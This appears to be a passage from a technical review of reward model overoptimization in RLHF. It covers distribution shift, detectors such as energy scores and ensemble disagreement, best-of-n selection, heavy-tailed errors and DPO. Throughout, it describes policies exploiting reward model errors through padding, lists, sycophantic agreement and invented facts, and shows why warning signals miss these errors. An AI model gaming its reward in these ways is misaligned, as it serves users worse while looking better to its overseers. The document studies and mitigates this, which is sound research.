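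On familiar data, the explicit reward models beat the implicit ones only slightly more often than not, in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data they won more than 90% of the time, by an average of 3 points and at most 7. Lin and colleagues also used each kind to label responses for two rounds of iterative DPO, in which both the policy and the prompts changed. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

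### How much a reward model depends on wording

One of the two kinds of reward model generalizes better to new text, even when both use the same network, training data and loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the difference to wording. In a small experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred response always agreed and the rejected one disagreed, and each came from a list of four handwritten sentences. The researchers trained the models on 80 prompts, then tested them on old and new prompts with both the original responses and reworded ones.

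| Prompts | Responses | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original | 100% | 100% |
| New | Original | 100% | 100% |
| Old | Reworded | 100% | 2.2% |
| New | Reworded | 100% | 1.9% |

New prompts harmed neither the explicit nor the implicit reward model. New wording reversed nearly all of the implicit model's rankings but did not harm the explicit model.

A simplified case shows how the implicit reward model can fail. Suppose every response is a single token, a unit of text such as a short word, and training changes only the network's output layer. This layer has a vector U_w for each token w. If h(x) is the network's internal representation of the prompt, the log-probability of a minus the log-probability of b is

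(U_a − U_b) · h(x).

Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" changes only the vectors for those two tokens. The vectors for "sure" and "never" stay the same, so their relative probability does too. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, and the reward model cannot rank them, however similar "sure" is to "yes" in meaning. An explicit reward model instead computes u · h(x, y), where h(x, y) represents the prompt and response together and u is a single vector shared by all responses. If the network represents "sure" and "yes" similarly, raising the score of one raises the score of the other. Razin and colleagues show that with longer responses, training can even move an implicit reward model's score for a reworded response in the wrong direction, as happened in the experiment.

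Results were less extreme on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on test-set responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, with the prompts unchanged, and on mathematics and programming.

| Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
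|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same pairs, responses paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Same pairs, responses in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Same pairs, responses in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Programming (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward models lost 6.5 points when the responses were paraphrased and about 9 to 11 when they were translated. The paraphrases are closer to policy drift than LeVine and colleagues' scrambled text, because they are fluent English and mostly keep the original meaning. The researchers checked 40 by hand and found only one that didn't. However, GPT-4.1 was told to reuse as few of the original words as possible, which may change the wording more than a policy would. Each test set also had only 200 pairs.

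### New kinds of task

The mathematics and programming tests changed both the prompts and the responses. The results vary widely, and the implicit reward models did better on two of these tests than on UltraFeedback. The tests differ in difficulty, so the changes in accuracy don't measure the effect of the shift.

Razin and colleagues also trained a second set of reward models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which allows a fairer comparison. On RewardMATH's own test pairs, the explicit reward models trained on mathematics were 97.1% accurate, compared with 59.4% for those trained on UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback's test pairs, they were 48.7% accurate, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 75.2% for those trained on UltraFeedback. Training on the wrong subject therefore lowered accuracy by 38 points on RewardMATH and 27 on UltraFeedback, far more than paraphrasing or translating the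 responses did. A new subject also brings new responses, but they are new because the prompts ask for something different.

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) studied AI agents, varying the policy and the type of task separately. The study trained a model to predict whether an agent's attempt at a task would succeed, using the agent's actions and its environment's replies. For each new task, the predictor receives a few attempts labelled as successes or failures and classifies another attempt by which group it resembles more. The attempts came from three language models on three benchmarks, which covered customer service, calling software functions and medical diagnosis.

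The predictor scored a successful attempt above a failed one about 86% of the time when its training data included the policy being judged, 83.5% when the data covered only the other two policies, and 79.5% when it covered only one other policy. On a benchmark missing from the training data, the predictor did no better than an untrained version of the same network. So a new type of task did more damage than a new policy, which is the opposite of the order in LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment.

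Unlike an ordinary reward model, the predictor takes as input numerical summaries of the actions and replies, which discard much of the exact wording, and gets some information about each new task from the labelled attempts. Both features help it cope with new policies. The three policies also had not been trained against the predictor, so their training did not reward exploiting its mistakes.

### Reward models from a different family

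The mismatched reward models that did badly in the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues might seem to compare the two shifts directly in actual training. The runs started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. "Tulu data" means that the reward model's training data included the preference data set whose prompts the researchers used for PPO.

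| Reward model's origin | Training data | Reward models | Score after PPO | Score with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu data | 9 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork data only | 2 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu data | 3 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

A reward model from another family did more damage than one trained on other prompts, but the families differ in the network the reward model started from, not in the responses it was trained on. One of the Llama-based reward models was trained on exactly the same labelled prompts and responses as several of the Tulu-based ones. Its policy reached 56.4, while the policies trained with the Tulu-based reward models all reached at least 59.5. Even the difference between the starting networks was limited,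 since Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model.

The family mismatch may still make a reward model more vulnerable to response shift. The Llama-based reward models had the best results with best-of-16 sampling and fell behind only with PPO, which changes the policy. This would be expected if they judged the starting policy's responses well but generalised poorly to responses from later in training. Another possible explanation is that their scores for this policy's responses were too close together to train it quickly. The results fit both explanations.

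Malik and colleagues also gave reward models from three families the same responses to 977 prompts. Each family tended to rank the outputs of its own base model, or of closely related models, higher than the other families did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without making it more capable, though the experiment didn't test this.

The Skywork result doesn't isolate the effect of new prompts either. The Tulu preference data contain responses from the starting policy, so training a reward model only on Skywork data leaves out both the PPO prompts and that policy's responses to them. Either omission could explain the model's worse results.

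### What decides the order

New responses did more damage than new prompts when researchers translated or reworded text but kept the task the same, while new prompts did more when the task also changed. The size of each shift partly explains this, because a French version of a Reddit post is much closer to the original than a mathematics problem is. However, there is no common unit for comparing the sizes of prompt and response shifts. Researchers can calculate the KL divergence between two policies from the probabilities each assigns to responses, but they rarely have such probabilities for users' prompts.

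The effect also depends on whether the shift changes the features that the reward model relies on. Rewording reversed the rankings of an implicit reward model that relied on particular words, but not those of an explicit one that had learned to recognise agreement. Training can reduce this dependence on wording. In *reWordBench* (2025), reward models trained to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores lost less accuracy than ordinary reward models when the text changed in other ways, including ways quite unlike paraphrasing.

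An ordinary RLHF run that reuses the labelled prompts has no prompt shift, so any damage from unfamiliar text comes from the responses. If a developer uses a reward model trained on chat to train a policy on mathematics, its accuracy may be near chance before the policy has changed. The policy can then exploit the reward model's errors, so the new prompts also make later changes in the responses more harmful.

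Optimisation is particularly likely to change the features that matter. For example, training against a reward model that favours length makes responses longer, whereas translation leaves length roughly the same. To find out which shift matters more in a particular run, a developer could label pairs from the starting and current policies on both the old and new prompts, then apply the retraining control described earlier to each of the four sets.

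## Can a training run detect that its reward model has become unreliable?

A developer can use gold labels to measure directly how often a reward model is wrong, but rarely has them for every checkpoint. A training run produces other numbers that might serve as warnings, and most are easy to record. A useful warning sign has to rise when the reward model makes more mistakes and stay low when the policy is only getting better. Such a sign is hard to find because successful training also changes what the policy writes.

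### Distance from the starting policy

A training run can easily monitor KL divergence, since it already computes the probability ratios for the penalty, but KL divergence doesn't show whether the policy has moved towards text that the reward model misjudges. In the earlier example with plain, good and padded answers, the policy at β = 0.5 had moved 1.20 nats and had an average gold reward of −0.04. A policy that wrote good answers 75% of the time and kept the original ratio of plain to padded ones would also have moved 1.20 nats, but its average gold reward would be 0.75.

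No single KL threshold suits every run either. In the padded-answer example the gold reward peaks at about 0.2 nats, but in the normally distributed example it is still rising at 4 nats. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone while barely changing its overall KL divergence.

A more relevant quantity is how well the reward model's training data cover the policy's text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, estimated this token by token. They trained the reward model to predict the next token of its own training responses as well as to score them, and called a response unsupported if this prediction gave any of its tokens essentially zero probability. They then paired responses from RLHF runs with the starting policy's responses to the same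 prompts. The proxy reward model agreed with a gold model's ranking on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

This comes close to a direct observation of drift causing error, but other explanations are possible. A longer response has more chances to contain an unsupported token, and by late training the optimisation has already favoured responses that the proxy overrates. Dai and colleagues addressed part of this objection in a second experiment, where they changed PPO to give unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, which steers the policy away from them. The gold reward then kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to overoptimise. So the kind of text the policy moved towards mattered, as well as how far it moved.

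### The energy score

A developer who can see only a reward model's scores can't run that test. LeVine and colleagues tried a detector that needs nothing else. They borrowed the energy score from research on classifiers and applied it to a prompt x with responses A and B:

S = −log( exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) ).

A classifier's raw outputs tend to be large when an input resembles its training examples. Energy falls as those outputs rise, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. A pair of responses with rewards of 2 and 1 has an energy of −2.31, while a pair with rewards of −1 and −2 has an energy of 0.69 and so looks less familiar.

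LeVine and colleagues tested the score on the translated summaries described in the previous section. They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. They also report the share of familiar pairs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the shifted ones.

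| Translated text | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

An AUROC of 72.8% is of little use for picking out bad samples. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs have shifted responses. Catching 475 of them means also flagging about 6,790 of the 9,500 familiar pairs, so only 6.5% of the flagged pairs are shifted, compared with 5% of all pairs. If the energy scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a stricter threshold that flags only 5% of familiar pairs catches about 22% of the shifted ones.

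Detecting a change in the whole distribution is much easier. Under the same assumption, comparing the average energy of about 21 familiar pairs with that of 21 shifted ones would reveal the difference 80% of the time. But the reward model doesn't necessarily misjudge unfamiliar text. It still correctly ranked about two thirds of the pairs with translated responses, so even a perfect detector of translation would mostly flag correct rankings. The energy score also worked worst on mild shifts, where LeVine and colleagues found the reward model overconfident.

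Reinforcement learning creates a more basic problem for this detector, because training raises the proxy reward and higher rewards mean lower energy. The policy's outputs therefore look more familiar as optimisation proceeds. In the padded-answer example, the pair of plain answers has an energy of −0.69 and the pair of padded answers has −3.69. The detector would rate the padded pair as more familiar, even though its scores are badly wrong. LeVine and colleagues didn't test the score on an optimised policy, and translation doesn't push rewards upwards in this way.

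### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in some random choice, such as the order of their training examples. Its members should give a response similar scores if the labelled data determine its score, and more varied scores if the data provide little information about it, so a wide spread can serve as a warning. The policy can also train on a combination of the scores that takes the spread into account.

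Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores. The first uses the mean, and the second, worst-case optimisation, uses the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, uses the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies them to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Scores from five members | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
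|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the second response is good and the other two are bad. The mean ranks the first response above the second, while both conservative rules reverse that order because one member gave the first response a low score. None of the rules corrects the error on the third response, which all five members overrate.

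In the main experiments, each ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters. They shared a pretrained network and 46,000 labelled prompts, and differed only in the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard.

With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither conservative rule showed any overoptimization, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. Optimizing the ensemble's mean reward did cause overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

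In PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2.

Coste and colleagues also recorded the variance between ensemble members during PPO, which directly tests whether disagreement can serve as a warning sign. When the policy trained on the mean score, the variance almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. The members had identical training data, but their scores for the policy's text increasingly diverged, as one would expect if the data covered that text poorly. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%, but this is harder to interpret because training on the penalty holds the variance down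 whether or not the errors shrink. The variance also started much higher with noisy labels, so a threshold from one run wouldn't transfer to another.

### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using data labelled by people. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, it was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

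When two reward models with similar accuracy but different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on both the summarisation and dialogue tasks. During RLHF on the summarisation task, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how closely pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking. Agreement fell during training, and fell most under weak KL penalties. It was also lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

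Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds also worked better. In best-of-n sampling on the summaries, the policy's win rate over the starting policy, as judged by a larger T5 model, was 90% with such an ensemble, 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3% with a single reward model. With RLHF, the judge's score sometimes fell as the training objective improved. This happened often with single reward models, in many cases with ensembles that shared a pretraining seed, and rarely with ensembles that had different pretraining seeds.

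But even the diverse ensembles had errors in common, and the policies exploited them. In the dialogue data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses. After RLHF, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both when the reward came from the full ensemble and when it came from any one of three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors easier to avoid.

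Disagreement between two reward models sets a lower limit on their average error rate but no useful upper limit. If they rank a pair differently, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement on 10% of pairs implies an average error rate of at least 5%. They could both be wrong on the other 90%, so the average error rate could in principle be as high as 95%.

Shared errors are especially likely far from the training data. Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per extra 100 words. A good answer with 100 extra words gets a worst-case score of 0.8, and a padded answer with 300 extra words gets 2.4, so the padded answer ranks higher even when the ensemble uses its lowest score. The standard deviation between members triples, from 0.14 to 0.42. A monitor would detect that increase, but it would be the same if the longer answer were better. Eisenstein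 and colleagues note more generally that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training examples, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Ensembles did much better for Coste and colleagues, even though the ensemble members all shared one pretrained network. One likely reason is that the same gold model supplied the training labels and scored the results, so the labels contained no bias that was absent from the scoring. Human labels can contain such a bias, and every member will learn it.

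### Newer estimates of uncertainty

Part of the later work concerns how to turn uncertainty into a reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the three rules from one formula:

effective reward = −β · log( average of exp(−rᵢ/β) ),

where the average runs over the members' scores rᵢ and a smaller β means more caution. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Real ensembles can be far from normal. For the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, with β = 0.2, the exact formula gives −1.7 and the variance penalty gives −8, far below anything that a member actually predicted.

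Hahami and colleagues also calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%, so a warning about a single response is very noisy. Averaging over many responses helps only partly, because the same five models score them all.

Other methods estimate uncertainty with less computation than training several complete reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four of them: ensembles of small output heads, ensembles of lightweight adapters, random dropout of parts of the network, and a Bayesian treatment of the final layer. No method was consistently best. The choice and size of the starting network mattered most, but the benefit of larger networks tapered off, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. The tests used a fixed benchmark, so they don't show how the estimates behave as a policy drifts.

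Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict a range for each response's gold score. They used held-out labelled responses to set the width of the ranges so that they contain the gold score 90% of the time. On UltraFeedback, the half of the responses with the narrowest ranges had a mean squared error of 0.38. The half with the lowest uncertainty under an ordinary ensemble had an error of 0.47, and a random half scored without any uncertainty estimate had an error of 1.48. The ranges therefore identify unreliable scores well on familiar data. But the 90% guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and a policy in training violates that assumption. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe drift may make the method less reliable, and they report no tests on a policy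 in training.

The networks' internal activations may also provide warnings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the policy's activations differed clearly between overoptimised and normal responses. However, the same response also produced very different activations at different training steps, so a change in activations alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a test that alters the policy's outputs in controlled ways during training and measures how the reward changes. This can reveal possible errors without gold labels, but only the kinds that someone thought to test for. For example, if adding bullet points to an otherwise unchanged answer sharply raised its score, that would suggest an error.

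### Checking the warnings against gold rewards

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement between two reward models during reinforcement learning identifies the responses most worth checking. They trained a small Qwen policy against a Qwen reward model, the proxy, and used a Llama-based reward model for comparison. They flagged a response when the proxy scored it above the Llama model by more than a fixed threshold, chosen to flag 5% of the starting policy's outputs. A flagged response received its gold reward instead of the proxy reward, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by too much.

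The share of responses flagged rose to 8.2% during training, so disagreement increased as the policy drifted. But checking flagged responses was about as useful as checking random ones. Either way, every thousand checks raised the final policy's win rate over the starting policy by between 0.26 and 0.28 percentage points. The policy may also have begun to adapt to the threshold, since 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below it, but the difference from runs with random checks could be due to chance.

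The two reward models also shared some errors. Both scored responses that accepted a user's wrong suggestion about as highly as responses that didn't, although the gold reward was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower for those that accepted it. Comparing the two scores can't reveal that error, but it can help detect invented facts about things that don't exist, which the Qwen model rewarded and the Llama model did not. Training on the lower of the two scores gave a win rate of 61.4%, worse than the 66.6% from training on the Qwen model alone. Only two runs tested this method, and they used two reward models rather than the five in Coste and colleagues' ensembles.

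Random checks also give a developer with a few gold labels an unbiased estimate of the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs. Labeling only flagged responses would not reveal the errors that the flags missed.

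## Can overoptimization happen while the policy stays within familiar text?

Overoptimization can happen within familiar text, but the explanation depends on what "familiar" means. On the strictest reading, the policy produces every response exactly as often as it did before training. Its average proxy and gold rewards then can't change, so no optimization has taken place.

Under a looser reading, the policy can change how often it writes each response, as long as the reward model's training data cover the responses that become common. Statisticians would still call this a distribution shift, because some importance weights differ from one. But the reward model learned from plenty of similar text, so unfamiliarity can't explain its errors.

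The useful question is what happens when a policy only reweights responses that the training data cover well. A looser definition of familiar text would include any response that had some chance of appearing in the data. Language models give every text a positive probability, so if the starting policy wrote the training responses, every later policy would stay within familiar text, even one that produces gibberish. If the definition included only the responses that annotators saw, almost any new paragraph would be unfamiliar, including one from the starting policy.

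### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling is the clearest case, because the starting policy generates every candidate and only the selection changes the output. The reward model scores the same kind of text it was trained on, as accurately as it would score a held-out test set.

In the earlier example, the gold reward and the reward model's error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy reward is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so with n = 100 the winning candidate's proxy reward averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Gold reward and error contribute equally to the sum, so each averages 1.77 for the winner. The reward model therefore overrates the winner by 1.77 on average, although its average error over all the candidates is zero. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf,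 Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

The response selected by best-of-100 sampling need not be unusual text. About one in 165 of the starting policy's responses has a proxy reward of at least 3.55, so a training set of 10,000 pairs would contain about 120 such responses. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most log 100 − 99/100, or 3.6 nats.

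In this example the gap grows with n, but the gold reward never falls. Best-of-n can also make the gold reward fall, as it does with the plain, good and padded answers from the earlier example:

| n | KL divergence, at most | Normal errors: proxy | Normal errors: gold | Padded answers: proxy | Padded answers: gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
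| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.26 | −0.90 |

With padded answers, the gold reward peaks at 0.87 when n is 34. A set of 34 candidates usually includes a good answer and rarely includes a padded one. A set of 1,000 includes at least one padded answer 63% of the time, and the reward model then always scores a padded answer highest.

The difference between the two cases lies in the quality of the top scorers. Rank the starting policy's responses by proxy reward, and let g(u) be the average gold reward at percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The average gold reward under best-of-n is then

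∫₀¹ g(u) · n · u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the weight n · u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1, so the gold reward eventually falls if the highest scorers are worse than those just below them. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the gold reward has at most one turning point as n increases. This is true if g rises and then falls, but there can be two turning points if g rises, falls and rises again.

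The same decline occurs with trained reward models. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs of responses. The 1.4-billion-parameter policy that wrote those responses also wrote the candidates for best-of-n, up to 12,600 per prompt. In some of the runs with 25% label noise, the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. Gao and colleagues also trained their proxies on the policy's own responses, and found that the gold reward under best-of-n follows

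gold reward = d · (α − β·d), where d = √KL.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. In these best-of-n experiments, the reward model scored only text from the policy that had written its training responses, so labels on an earlier policy's text can't fully explain overoptimization.

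Good average accuracy on the starting policy's outputs doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in a deliberately difficult case, best-of-n can fall short of the best policy by at least about 0.17 · ε · √n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that real reward models need not err in the worst possible way, so the loss may be smaller in practice.

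How far one can safely optimise also depends on the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues model best-of-n as a choice among independent normal draws, guided by a limited number of comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain in gold reward is no more than

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The labels limit the gain once K exceeds the logarithm. To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of one policy's responses. The highest gold reward for any n up to 8,192 grew roughly in line with √log M, which explained 95% to 99% of its variation across settings. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase in labels would raise it by only 40%.

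More labels on the starting policy's outputs therefore keep helping, but slowly. Part of the benefit may come from covering more prompts, since the test prompts were always new. The smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000.

### A response compared only once

Padded answers appear in the training data, but rarely. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute overoptimization to this kind of sparse coverage. In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times, but A with C only once.

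Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A has a 73% chance of winning its one comparison with C. If C wins instead, raising its score further above A's always lowers the training loss, so the gap can grow without limit. A policy optimised against those scores ends up writing C, whose true reward is zero. This happens even though all three responses are in the data and the reward model is flexible enough to score each one correctly. Zhu and colleagues note that the fitted rewards would converge to the true ones if annotators kept comparing responses in the same proportions.

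The proposed remedy, iterative data smoothing, needs no new human labels. After each pass through the data, it replaces every label with a blend of the old label and the reward model's prediction. If annotators compared a pair many times, the reward model learns the result before the pair's labels have changed much. For a rare pair, the prediction stays near 50% for longer, so the label drifts towards 50% and the two scores remain close together.

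Zhu and colleagues tested this on a 125-million-parameter policy, with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. The policy began to overoptimize within a few thousand PPO steps under ordinary reward model training, but the gold reward kept rising when they used smoothing. Both methods used the same comparisons, so fresher data can't explain the improvement. The result supports the idea that noise in the existing labels causes some overoptimization, although smoothing may also help by making scores less extreme. Zhu and colleagues add that biased labels may contribute too.

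### Errors with heavy tails

In the example with normal distributions, selection partly favored errors but still improved the gold reward. Whether the gold reward improves depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for a power law. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

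Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves any desired average proxy reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof makes extremely high-scoring responses slightly more common. Suppose that the probability of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Two modified policies, each of which raises the average proxy reward by about 15, show how cheap this is:

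| Responses made more common | Their new share | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Those scoring above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| Those scoring above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same increase would require at least 150 nats.

Both policies leave at least 99% of their outputs distributed as before. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average gain approaches zero as the KL divergence approaches zero, no matter how high the proxy reward is. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the gold reward. However, it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty is more likely to raise both the proxy reward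 and the divergence.

Another of their theorems, which does assume that the error is independent of the gold reward, covers keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold reward, the average gold reward of the kept responses returns to the starting policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy reward is then far more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality.

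A simpler error has a similar effect in best-of-n. Suppose the gold reward is standard normal and the reward model mistakenly adds 100 points to one response in a thousand, regardless of quality. The best of 100 responses has an average gold reward of 2.27, but the average falls to 1.37 for the best of 1,000, because the larger set usually contains at least one response with the extra points and the winner then comes from those few.

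Light tails and independence together give the opposite result. If the gold reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises it without limit. The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β). When r is gold reward plus error, this factor splits into exp(gold/β) × exp(error/β). If the two are independent, reweighting by the error leaves the distribution of gold rewards unchanged. The error therefore moves the policy further from its starting point than necessary but doesn't reduce quality.

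The available evidence suggests that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, and the rewards looked approximately normal. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model also looked normal on 16,000 texts from a chat model, though its results on random tokens were less clear. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that would let a policy raise its reward much with little KL divergence. A policy that produced the best sequence from the search in 1% of its outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

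These tests used a sample of 16,000 texts, which gives little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and a search that covered only a tiny part of all possible text. They also measured the tail of the reward rather than that of the error, although it would be unusual for the error to be heavy-tailed when the reward is light-tailed.

The gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which would not have happened if the reward model's errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors most likely depend on quality, so the responses a reward model most overrates, such as padded answers, also tend to be bad. They acknowledge that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the public ones they tested.

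### Training without a reward model

In RLHF, a reward model scores new text that the policy generates, so training can reinforce text that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Direct alignment methods such as DPO train the policy on a fixed set of labelled pairs and never score new samples. If overoptimization required a reward model to score unfamiliar text during training, these methods should avoid it.

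Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms such as DPO do not avoid overoptimization. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, making one pass through the data in each run. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions, and tried seven strengths of KL penalty for each. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the data set.

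For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under weak KL penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies peaked a quarter of the way through the pass, after about 23,000 pairs, and got worse as the divergence kept growing. No pair had appeared twice by then, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter policies got worse almost immediately, while the largest were more robust. IPO was less vulnerable than the other two methods. With 256 posts, the standard error of a win rate is about three percentage points, so the repeated pattern is stronger evidence than any single dip.

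Although the training pairs stay the same, the policy can still move probability to responses that appear in none of them, and GPT-4 judges what the policy writes. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, there are three possible responses and two labels, which rank the first two responses in opposite orders. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of those two responses. A policy that writes each of them half the time achieves the minimum loss, but so does one that almost always writes the third response, about which the data contain no information. Liu and colleagues make the same point with their example of one comparison and three responses.

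Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, which contradictory preferences can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while assigning probability to unseen responses. They also trained a small network on an artificial task with one labelled preference, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

The evidence from the summarisation runs is less direct. As training went on, the policies became less likely to write the preferred summaries in the data, and so more likely to write something else. The win rate rose at first and then declined, so moving away from the labelled responses helped up to a point. The study didn't test whether the summaries that lost were the ones least like the training data.

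These experiments show that a policy can overoptimise without finding errors by trial and error, but not that it can do so while writing only familiar text. A policy trained on fixed data can still write text unlike that data.

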